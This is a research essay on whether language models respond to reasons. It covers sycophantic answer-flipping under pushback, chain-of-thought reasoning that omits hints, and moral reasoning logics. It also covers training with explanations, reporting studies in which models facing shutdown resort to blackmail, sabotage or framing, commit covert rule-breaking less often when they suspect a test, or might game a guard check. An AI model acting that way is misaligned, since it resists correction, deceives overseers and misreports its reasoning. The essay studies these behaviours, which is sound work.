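All four models often responded to evidence, but only Qwen3-8B usually kept its right answers under pressure. The figures do not show that pressure moves Llama 3.1 8B more than evidence does, because the pressure figure covers questions it first answered correctly and the evidence figure covers questions it first got wrong. Trusting a note less when a user presents it as his opinion is also not clearly a mistake, since an opinion is usually weaker evidence than a reference work.

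### Are you sure?

A user who says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" has given some reason to check the answer, but no reason for a different one. A model that responds to reasons should therefore look again, correct its mistakes and keep its right answers.

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) sent this message to four small models after they answered multiple-choice questions. He varied how much each model could write before it had to give its final answer. The table shows results for three of the four models on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions.

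| Model | Maximum reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 256 tokens | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 points |
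| OLMo 2 7B | 1,024 tokens | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 points |

With long replies, Qwen3-4B started with about 660 right answers and 340 wrong ones out of 1,000. It abandoned 13.6% of the right answers, or about 90, and corrected 43.2% of the wrong ones, or about 147. So it ended with about 57 more right answers than before. In general, if a is the share of answers that were right at first, k the share of those that the model abandons and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects, the change in accuracy is

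Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

The gains with long replies are statistically significant for both Qwen3 models, but not for OLMo 2 7B. The gains suggest that, given room to reason, the Qwen3 models check their answers to some extent instead of simply giving in to the challenge. Even with long replies, though, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90%. The wording of a reply can also be misleading. OLMo 2 7B began 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers.

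Lee also changed Qwen3-4B's internal activity when it had to answer without reasoning. The model then never abandoned a right answer, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. This suggests that, without reasoning, the model had a general tendency to change its answers, whether or not they were right.

He then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict which wrong answers a model would correct. The same probes helped predict which right answers it would abandon when replies were short, but when replies were long, the probes added nothing to what the model's confidence predicted. This suggests that reasoning allows a model to separate correcting a wrong answer from abandoning a right one. Ma and colleagues found that yielding to pressure and updating on evidence depend on many of the same components in the models they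 studied, which may help explain why training a model to resist pressure often also made it less responsive to evidence.

An explicit instruction did not help Qwen3-4B either. When Lee told it not to change its answer without a reason, the share of right answers it abandoned in short replies fell only from 7.9% to 7.3%, too small a difference to count as an effect.

The rates also depend on the test. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that pushback without argument changed 38.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 10.7% of Mistral 7B's, counting only questions that the models still answered correctly when the options were swapped. Ma and colleagues got 70.5% for Llama 3.1 8B with different questions and a challenge that suggested a wrong answer.

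### Larger models and better arguments

Small models like these may be a poor guide to the most capable ones. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that frontier models score so close to the limit of an older test of sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) that the test cannot show differences between them.

Newer tests still find sycophancy in larger models, at least about matters of opinion. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) compares 13 models' answers when a user asked for their opinion and when the user argued for a view. When asked directly, most models were sycophantic in 26% to 53% of cases. When the user argued, sycophancy became the most common result for 11 of the 13, and reached 85% to 94% for a group that included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

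Changing one's opinion after hearing an argument can be the right response, so a test of sensitivity to reasons should check whether better arguments have more effect. In a further test, language models played the user and tried to persuade the assistant. When the assistant started with no opinion, a weak model persuaded it 77% of the time and a frontier model 84%, so the quality of the arguments seems to have mattered little. Quality mattered more when the assistant already held a view.

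*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports a similarly mixed result from tests on older models, including GPT-4.1 nano and several Llama models. On average, the rebuttals that persuaded a model were slightly better argued than its original answer, by 0.89 points on a 25-point scale. But the most persuasive style of rebuttal had one of the lowest rates of getting models to correct their mistakes, at 17.1%.

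### Wording and distractions

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments could change when two options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", although the labels have no bearing on which option is morally better. They concluded that earlier claims about the moral views of language models were not justified, because the way the options were presented had affected the results. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

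Lazar reports better results with newer models, though on a different task. He and his colleagues asked models to list the morally relevant features in each of 1,000 short stories. They then added irrelevant details, an unrelated chat transcript, or material designed to distract. The lists changed little, except those of a very small model, which the additions badly confused. But this tests whether a model can identify the relevant features, and a model that can may still give them the wrong weight when it judges the case.

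Experimenters also have to decide what is irrelevant, which is itself a moral question. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) acknowledges that moral irrelevance is highly subjective and depends on context. Experimenters can safely treat the order of two options as irrelevant, but a detail about someone's upbringing might seem irrelevant to one reader and a partial excuse to another. If a model's verdict changes because of such a detail, it may be responding to a reason the experimenter overlooked.

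### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

The reasoning a model writes out before answering can leave out what influenced the answer, just as the shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude. In one test, the correct answer to every sample question was (A). This made the models more likely to choose (A) on the next question, but they gave other reasons for their answers. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), the general finding is that models can use their reasoning to rationalise answers that come from superficial cues.

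Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested newer reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each model the same questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's formatting. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time. Using a hint need not be a mistake, since a knowledgeable user's suggestion is some evidence. But if the reasoning leaves out a hint that decided the answer, a reader cannot tell why the model gave that answer.

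Other tests of DeepSeek-R1 gave very different figures. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that it described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. So no single figure measures how well even one model's stated reasons match its real ones.

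The problem also arises when researchers don't plant a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for it in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might say yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, and give a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and a tendency to say yes may explain both answers better than the arguments do. Models trained to reason at length did better, but their reasoning was not always faithful either.

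In all these cases, a model leaves out something that influenced it. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, found that a model can also state a good reason and then give an answer that contradicts it. They asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times without offering any new evidence. In one exchange, Qwen3-32B correctly answered C to a question about where tonsillar tissue is found. When the user asked whether it was sure, it worked through the question again, concluded that the answer was C, and then answered D.

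The researchers looked at the first time a model changed from a right answer to a wrong one. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-32B's written reasoning still reached the right answer in about half of these cases. The share was similar for GPT-OSS-20B but only about a fifth for Gemma 4 31B, which the researchers ran with its separate reasoning mode turned off. In the Qwen3-32B cases where the reasoning was right and the answer wrong, the model still gave the right letter the highest probability 84% of the time just before it wrote its answer, so the error seems to arise very late.

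In one set of questions, Qwen3-32B gave way to pressure on 12.0% when it reasoned first and on 30.1% when it did not. That fits Lee's finding that room to reason helps a model correct itself. But written reasoning is only partial evidence of what influenced a model's answer, because it can leave out a hint or reach a conclusion that the answer contradicts. Changing a consideration and seeing whether the answer changes is a better test, as it was for the shopper who always buys the same brand of milk.

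### Right answers and competence

Such tests matter because a right answer can come from memory. Commentaries on *Huckleberry Finn* are easy to find online, so a model that says Huck was right to protect Jim may be repeating what critics have written. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, distinguish performance (how well a system does on a task) from the competence it is supposed to reveal. If the training data contain the test questions or similar ones, good performance is weaker evidence of competence.

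Suppose a model that responds to moral reasons would judge a new dilemma correctly 90% of the time, and a model that doesn't would do so 30% of the time. A correct answer is then three times as likely from the first model. But if both models' training data included the dilemma and a good discussion of it, the second model might also be right 90% of the time, just by repeating the discussion. In that case, a correct answer would not help us tell which model we had.

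It helps to alter the case so that the remembered answer would be wrong. A tester could turn Jim into a man fleeing after a murder and see whether the model still answers that Huck should lie for him. Contamination weakens negative results less. Even if Qwen3-4B had memorised the answers to some of the MMLU questions, its tendency to abandon them when a user asked whether it was sure would be just as much of a failure.

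In *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and several universities, apply the same distinction to ethics. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* defines moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Kant's shopkeeper shows moral performance without moral competence. Haas and colleagues propose both adversarial and confirmatory tests. Presumably, the adversarial tests would be designed to expose a model that gets the right answer in the wrong way, and the confirmatory ones to find evidence that it relies on the right considerations. The paper also warns that people around the world disagree about morality, so a test cannot assume one correct answer to every question.

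The University of Alabama at Birmingham, co-author Joshua May's university, gives organ transplant allocation as an example of why this matters. A model might agree with doctors in every test case because the patients who should come first also happened to have the longest medical records. It could then make serious mistakes at a hospital that keeps short records.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests may not adequately measure the moral reasoning models need in real use, because the tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgments.

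A model can also fail a test of an ability it has. Lee's short replies made Qwen3-4B look much worse at correcting itself than it was. In another example, Lazar describes how the best models scored only about 60% to 70% on a set of 1,000 moral cases, which were marked using detailed criteria written by philosophers. When he and a colleague removed ambiguities from the criteria, the scores improved significantly. He concludes that developers have solved, or could solve, the problem of getting models to reason well about individual written cases.

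But he also points out that whoever writes a short description of a moral problem has already noticed most of what matters. An assistant that handles someone's email gets no such description, so it has to notice for itself that a message in a long thread is private, and then not forward it.

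## How could sensitivity to reasons be built or trained?

The developers of an email assistant could program its reasons for not forwarding private messages as rules with exceptions. They could instead train a language model on explanations of why privacy matters, or let it work among people and other agents who object when someone forwards a private message. Researchers have tried all three methods. In each, the system first gets its reasons from somebody else, so the hard part is getting it to handle cases its teachers did not foresee.

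### A logic for reasons

Writing reasons into a program requires a theory of how they combine. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, point out that neither ordinary logic nor decision theory mentions reasons. Horty's theory treats a reason as the premise of a default, a rule that holds unless something defeats it. "If Tweety is a bird, Tweety can fly" is a default. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird may conclude that he can fly, but should withdraw that conclusion on hearing that he is a penguin. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

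Nair and Horty give the example of someone who has promised to meet Emma for lunch and, on the way, sees her friend Max drowning in a canal. In Horty's theory, the case has these parts:

- **Facts:** She promised to meet Emma, Max is drowning, and she cannot both meet Emma and rescue Max.
- **Default 1:** promise → meet Emma
- **Default 2:** Max is drowning → rescue Max
- **Priority:** Default 1 < Default 2

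A default applies when its premise is true, so both apply here. In the theory, a set of defaults to act on must contain every default that applies and isn't blocked, and no others. A default is blocked if its conclusion is incompatible with the conclusions of the defaults in the set, or if a higher-ranking default that applies favours something incompatible with that conclusion.

| Set of defaults | Does it pass? |
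|---|---|
| Neither | No, because nothing blocks default 2, so the set should contain it |
| Default 1 only | No, because default 2 applies, ranks higher and conflicts with it |
| Both | No, because she cannot do both |
| Default 2 only | Yes |

She therefore ought to rescue Max. If neither default ranked above the other, the second and fourth sets would both pass, and the logic would leave the choice open. The same method works for beliefs. *Reasons as Defaults*, a review of Horty's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, uses the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If the default that Quakers are pacifists ranks above the default that Republicans are not, the theory implies that Nixon was a pacifist.

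Default 1 still applies after another default overrides it. It should, because the promise is still a reason to meet Emma and explains why an apology is due afterwards. Discussing a similar case, Knoks and Slavkovik point out that a single reward signal in reinforcement learning leaves room for only one kind of moral reason, so it represents promises and dangers as amounts of the same thing.

Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) extends the theory to undermining defeat, as when Emma phones to cancel lunch and the promise no longer counts in favour of going. It also allows priorities among defaults to be derived from other defaults. For example, a hospital could have a default, with its own exceptions, that emergencies outrank appointments.

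The logic doesn't determine which defaults to include or how to rank them. It also compares reasons by rank, not by weight. Suppose she would rather not go to lunch because it is cold, she is tired and the restaurant is noisy. If the promise outranks each of these reasons, it wins no matter how many there are, though enough small reasons should sometimes outweigh a larger one. Nair and Horty list how reasons combine among the questions that existing theories neglect or answer inadequately.

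### GRACE

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, use Horty's logic to control an artificial agent. They object to designs in which a single function handles both the agent's goals and the norms it should follow, because nobody can then see why it acted or correct one part without disturbing the other. GRACE divides the work among three modules:

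1. The Moral Module applies its defaults to the situation and lists the permissible types of action, such as protecting a piece of information.
2. The Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, chooses a particular action of a permitted type that best serves its goal.
3. The Guard checks the action and blocks it if it does not belong to a permitted type.

A Moral Advisor, which may be a person, a committee or another system, reviews what the agent does. When the agent does something wrong, the advisor states what type of action the agent should have taken and for what reason.

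Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant. It starts with a default to protect private information and a higher-ranking default to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private and he has not expressed a wish, so only the privacy default applies. Calling for help would disclose where he is, so the assistant does nothing.

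The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the danger because it was foreseeable. The Moral Module checks its list of permissible types and, because reporting was not on it, infers that its rules were at fault. It adds a default to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above every default that applied in this case, which was only the privacy default.

Now suppose the patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. Reporting outranks privacy, but nobody has ranked reporting against the patient's wishes. The Moral Module therefore permits either reporting the danger or respecting his request, and leaves the choice to the module that pursues the assistant's goals. If that module dials a number to report the danger, the Guard can check that it is an emergency number.

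The example shows that the system can acquire a reason from one correction but infers little from it. Most people who learned that a patient's safety matters more than his privacy would at least suspect that it also matters more than his request to be left alone. The assistant needs another correction, and unless an advisor anticipates the case, that correction comes only after the assistant has done the wrong thing.

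Researchers have built two small demonstrations of the approach, one with reinforcement learning and one with a language model. Jahn and colleagues are still developing a full version and plan to measure how much the constraints reduce the agent's performance, how reliably it follows them in new situations, and how well it learns from real human advisors.

### Reasons nobody wrote down

It would help if a system could derive new reasons, since no advisor can list them all. Nair and Horty describe someone with $15 who has promised $5 each to a friend and a charity. A cinema ticket costs $7, so she seems to have a reason not to go to the cinema, although nobody gave her that reason directly.

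It is harder to state a general rule for such derivations. Here are two that look harmless. If you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it entails. And if you ought to do each of two compatible things, you ought to do both. Nair and Horty show what happens when obligations conflict:

1. You ought to meet Sam for a drink, and you also ought not to meet him.
2. Meeting Sam entails meeting him or throwing him into a canal, so you ought to do one or the other.
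3. This is compatible with not meeting him, so you ought to do one or the other and also not meet him.
4. The only way to do that is to throw him into the canal, so you ought to throw Sam into a canal.

Muskalla (2025), in *Causal Anticipation for Reason-Based AI Alignment*, derives reasons from causes instead. Suppose a system has only one default, to rescue villagers who are in danger of a flood. The dam above the village shows signs of weakness. The system should reinforce the dam now and not wait for it to burst, but nothing in its rules tells it to. Muskalla proposes that a reason to end a bad state gives rise to a reason to prevent it if three conditions hold:

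1. Something present now, such as the weakness in the dam, is a cause of the bad state.
2. The preventive action, such as reinforcing the dam, would keep the bad state from occurring.
3. The original action, such as the rescue, aims at ending the bad state.

The third condition excludes some absurd results. A self-driving car should slow down when children are nearby, but the purpose of slowing down is not to make the children go away. So this gives the car no reason to keep children from approaching the road.

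Muskalla acknowledges that the third condition is still imprecise, and someone would have to make it precise before a program could use it. He suggests checking whether the original action ends the state. But having lunch with Emma ends the state of owing her a lunch. If her phone call would lead you to promise her one, and ignoring the call would prevent that, the test implies that you have a reason to ignore it. Muskalla could reply that keeping a promise does not aim at getting rid of promises, but a program would then need to test for aims as well as effects.

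Muskalla's examples concern dangers that the system didn't cause, but a system also has to foresee which reasons its own actions will create. If an assistant controls the dam's gates, it should expect that opening them will endanger the villagers and give it a reason to rescue them, and it should count this against opening the gates. If it promises a patient that it will keep a secret, it will have a new reason to stay silent. Muskalla's method assumes that the system has an accurate model of causes and that their effects are certain. He leaves uncertain effects, which are the usual case, to future work.

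### Which part responds?

Suppose Kant's shopkeeper hired a clerk who vetoed any price that cheated a child. The shop would then charge children fairly because cheating them would be wrong, but the shopkeeper would still care only about his profits. Similarly, GRACE's Moral Module works with reasons, but the agent inside the Decision-Making Module may treat the limit to permitted types of action as an obstacle to its goal. Such an agent might learn to choose actions that pass the Guard's check but defeat the check's purpose. Jahn and colleagues claim only that the whole system can behave as if it were a moral agent, not that it is one.

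One major advantage of GRACE is that one can check whether the Moral Module based a verdict on a certain reason by looking up which default produced it, whereas a language model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. This check doesn't cover choices between two permitted types of action, which the Decision-Making Module makes in its own way. Some part of the system also has to recognise that a message contains private information or a threat of harm before any default can apply.

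The rule about harm would therefore need to be tested on messages that nobody had in mind when writing it. One patient might give away his belongings and thank the assistant for everything, without mentioning harm. Another might repeat the original message word for word while rehearsing a play. If the assistant called for help only in the first case, without a new rule for either, it would be responding to the danger rather than to particular words.

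### Teaching the grounds

A person who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a language model whether she can stop, since she feels well. If raters reward the answer that she should talk to her doctor first, the model becomes more likely to give it, but the reward contains no information about why the answer is good. A developer could also train the model on text explaining that high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so feeling well is no evidence that she can stop taking the tablets.

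The difference would appear if someone else asked whether he could stop taking cough syrup now that his cough has gone. Cough syrup only relieves the cough, so here feeling well is a good reason to stop. A model that had learned to send people to their doctor whenever they mention stopping a medicine would do so again, while one that had learned the reasons for the first answer would tell him to stop.

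Developers moved towards explanations in stages. In 2022 Anthropic introduced a method called Constitutional AI, which replaced many human ratings with a list of written principles. According to *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model criticised and revised its own answers using one randomly chosen principle at a time, and the results became training data. The principles were fixed, and the model did not repeat this process when answering users.

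Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described a different method in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). They gave a model the company's written safety policies along with a request, and the model reasoned about how the policies applied before answering. They then removed the policies from the request and trained the model on the reasoning and the answer, so that it learned to recall the relevant policy. In a second stage, another model that could see the policies rewarded good answers. This method teaches a model to reason from rules, but the model may not learn why the rules are good.

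In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported using deliberative alignment to discourage covert actions such as secretly breaking rules. In tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often included remarks that it might be taking a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. So part of the improvement may be the conditional compliance that Baum and colleagues warn about.

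In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list of principles in its constitution with a long document written mainly for the model. Anthropic kept a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons, but mostly used the document to explain what it wants and why. For example, it asks the model not to undermine human oversight because training is imperfect and a model could have harmful values without knowing it. Anthropic also gives a reason for preferring explanations to rules. A model trained always to recommend professional help when a user mentions her feelings, even when this does not help her, might learn that it should protect itself rather than the user.

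### Experiments with explanations

Researchers at Anthropic tested this idea in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), using fictional scenarios in which a model acts as an agent and can achieve its goals by unethical means. In one, the model reads a company's email and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of further training and compared how often each resulting model resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

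| Further training | Amount of text | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Right actions in similar scenarios | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Right actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The training examples in the second and third rows always showed the model behaving well, but those in the third row more often explained its choice. The last row is the most striking because its examples never put the model itself in a dilemma. Instead, a user might ask how to deal with a situation in which breaking a norm would help her reach a reasonable goal, and the model would give careful advice. Training on this advice changed how the model behaved when acting for itself, and the model trained this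 way also did best on a broader assessment of misconduct.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of misconduct rose to 19%, which suggests that advice on ethical subjects was not enough by itself. But the rewriting may have changed the answers in several ways, so the experiment does not prove that better reasons made the difference. Kutasov and colleagues also caution that their tests cover a limited range of situations.

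Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested more directly whether an explanation changes what a model learns from examples. They trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on documents explaining why it preferred certain cheeses. The first copy's documents gave the reason that the cheeses were affordable, and the second's that they were American. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards the first copy preferred affordable things in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

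The examples fitted both explanations, so the documents must have determined how the models extended them. We would expect this if the models had picked up the reasons. But the models came to act on whichever consideration they were given, even if it was a poor one, and being American is a poor reason to eat a cheese. A child can take over a parent's prejudices in the same way, though she may later question them.

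Li and colleagues also used the method on scenarios like the one with the engineer, with documents that explained, among other things, why a model should not put its own survival first. They compared it with the first stage of deliberative alignment, in which a model learns from examples that include reasoning.

| Model | Misconduct without this training | Examples with reasoning | Documents, then examples |
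|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

With enough examples, however, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. For that model, the explanations mainly reduced the number of examples it needed.

In a further experiment, the researchers compared three sets of documents based on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the reasons for them, and the third added more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misconduct. With only the basic rules, models sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this fell from 20% to 12% with more detailed rules and to 2% with explanations. This is the best evidence so far that explaining rules has an effect that adding rules does not, since someone who knows a rule's purpose can tell when an interpretation defeats it.

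### Knowing a principle without acting on it

Other experiments suggest that this kind of learning is fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which a model chooses crews for trading ships. One group of models first learned from documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, and another from documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both groups then saw 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, a model from the charter group followed the charter 90% of the time.

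They then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher broke the charter for profit. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, but when asked, it still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. It had also become more sensitive to price, and was less likely to choose the crew that the charter required when that crew was more expensive.

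The result is less strange than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples did not cover conflicts between the charter and profit. All the examples that covered such conflicts favoured profit. A new employee might also conclude that her firm did not take its charter seriously. But if she had accepted the charter because it was fair, she would presumably see the 164 cases as violations. The model's stated opinion stayed the same when its behaviour changed, which is a good reason not to rely on a model's statements about its principles.

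Baines and colleagues also tested whether models follow rules they have read about but never seen applied in the later examples. The charter had seven clauses, and the later examples covered only five. The documents raised the rate at which models followed the other two from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone following them. So the models did learn to follow clauses that the later examples left out, but much of the gain seems to have come from examples in the documents.

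When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of examples, the documents had even less effect. One model that wrote out its reasoning would consider the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then choose the profitable crew.

Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning. The two results may be compatible. Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour, which the constitution also favours, whereas the shipping game's rewards were as consistent with seeking profit as with following the charter. Explanations may therefore guide a model only as long as later training does not work against them. Kutasov and colleagues doubt that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Baines and colleagues add that they could reconstruct developers' methods only from public sources,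 and that developers may use better ones.

### Principles supplied afterwards

Bell and colleagues try to teach a model to apply principles without tying it to any particular ones. In each training example, the model gets 8 to 15 principles drawn at random from a pool of 125. It writes a draft, compares the draft with the principles, and revises it if necessary. During reinforcement learning, another model judges whether the revision is better than the draft. The judge also checks that the draft is no worse than what the original model would have written, since a model could otherwise earn rewards by writing bad drafts and improving them.

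The researchers then tested five models on principles the models had not seen in training. A language model acting as judge preferred their answers to those of the same models with ordinary instructions in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. It also preferred them in 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons with models that drafted and revised in the same way but had not been trained to do so. The advantage extended to medicine and finance, which were not part of the training.

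This is real generalisation, since the model cannot have memorised how to follow a principle it has never seen. But the model has learned to follow principles, and one can do that well without seeing any reason for them, as Broome's man does when he puts on his tie. Bell and colleagues report that their training did not weaken the models' existing safeguards against harmful principles. That training did not produce the safeguards, however, and a model that applies principles skilfully may still fail to see that a harmless-looking one is pointless.

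### A test for explained principles

All the misconduct tests share the weakness that a model would pass if it had merely learned to avoid blackmail, or to accept being shut down whatever the circumstances. After training on advice to users, the model in the scenario with the engineer reasoned that the shutdown was legitimate because the company's leaders had approved it. A tester could change that fact so that the order came from an intruder who had stolen the engineer's password. The model should still not blackmail anyone, but it should now warn the company before doing anything else.

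If the model warned the company only when the order was illegitimate, and did so for many kinds of evidence about legitimacy that its training had never mentioned, imitation would be a poor explanation of its behavior. The result would be stronger if the model kept to its principle after a few examples that violated it, but gave it up when shown that the reason for it no longer held. The models in the shipping game did not pass the first half of this test, and none of these experiments tried the second.

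### Learning what a group enforces

A model trained on a constitution gets its reasons from the people who wrote it. Children get most of their reasons from the people around them, and some researchers want artificial agents to learn norms the same way.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, has worked on several such projects. In *Normative Modules* (2024), Sarkar, Hadfield and colleagues gave agents built on language models a module for finding out which norms a group enforces. This module is software, unlike the inherited normativity module that Nozick proposed. A newcomer to an office faces a similar problem if everyone ignores the official dress code but obeys a handwritten notice about the fridge. The agents' environment contained several institutions that classified behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable. By interacting with others, an agent with the module learned which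 institution the group treated as authoritative and ignored the rest. Agents could then agree on what to punish, and they cooperated more stably than agents without the module.

In an earlier experiment, Köster, Hadfield-Menell, Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues (2022) used much simpler agents that learned by reinforcement to gather berries. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the harm came so long after eating it that the agents had trouble discovering the cause. They got better at avoiding it when other agents punished anyone who ate it. They did better still when a rule also banned a harmless berry, because this gave them more practice at enforcing rules.

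A community can thus give its members the benefit of a reason they do not know. An agent that avoids the poisonous berry to escape punishment stays healthy without learning that the berry is poisonous. But the agents also learned to avoid the harmless berry, and they could not have learned from the punishment that only one of the two rules had a good reason behind it.

In a more general account, *A Theory of Appropriateness* (2024), Leibo and colleagues suggest that people usually decide what to do by completing a pattern, as if answering the question "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?" A guest at a funeral, for example, lowers her voice without weighing reasons for it. Norms vary with place and role, and other people's approval and disapproval sustain them. Since language models also complete patterns, the theory suggests that they could learn what is appropriate in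 much the way people do.

If that is right, sensitivity to reasons differs less from better imitation than it seems to, because much of human conduct is skilled imitation. But Huckleberry Finn protects Jim even though boys like him do not protect runaway slaves. Leibo could answer that Huck completes a different pattern, that of a friend. That would leave open why Huck follows that pattern rather than the usual one. The obvious answer is that Jim has been good to him and is in danger, and these are reasons to protect him.

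In *Science Advances*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) examined how language models form conventions without any instruction to agree. They repeatedly paired random members of groups of between 24 and 200 copies of a model. Each member of a pair chose a name, such as a letter of the alphabet, from a list. Both received a reward if their choices matched and a penalty if they differed. An agent could see only its own recent rounds and had not been told it belonged to a group. The groups nevertheless settled on a single name. Groups could also develop a strong preference for certain names when individual agents had none, and a minority that always used a different name could get the whole group to adopt it.

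In this game, an agent has good reason to choose the name its partners have been choosing. But the agents' agreement on a name is only weak evidence that they treat their partners' choices as a reason, since far simpler programs that repeat whatever has worked can also arrive at a shared name.

### Enforcement and acceptance

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished between knowing a society's rules and accepting them. A smuggler, for example, may know very well which customs rules the officers enforce without accepting those rules. An outside observer may learn that people who break a certain rule usually meet with hostility, and use this to predict what will happen to him if he breaks it. Someone who accepts the rule treats a violation as a reason for the hostility, and criticises her own conduct by the same standard.

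So an agent with a normative module could track how a norm is enforced without accepting it, like the smuggler, or like a polite tourist who covers her shoulders in a church but doesn't think anyone ought to. Joining in the punishment is better evidence of acceptance, as it was for the three-year-olds who corrected a puppet. But the children gained nothing by correcting it, whereas an artificial agent may punish others because its training rewarded doing so.

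A researcher could test whether an agent accepts a norm by stopping all enforcement, making sure the agent has noticed, and seeing whether it still follows the norm and objects when others break it. Even that would not show sensitivity to the reasons for the norm, since an agent can wholeheartedly accept a silly rule. To test for that sensitivity, researchers would need to give the agents in the berry experiment evidence about the berries. If the agents learned that one kind was harmless and then stopped punishing anyone for eating it, while continuing to protect newcomers from the poisonous kind, they would be responding to the danger of poisoning, which is a reason for the second rule but not the first.

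Researchers could also test for sensitivity to reasons by adapting the experiment on conventions. Its committed minorities won by repetition and had no argument to offer, because no name was better than another. A new version could make one name better for everyone, perhaps because it is harder to confuse with the others, and let some of the minorities explain why it is better. If the agents respond to reasons, a minority that gives a good reason should need fewer members to change the group than one that only repeats itself or gives a bad reason.
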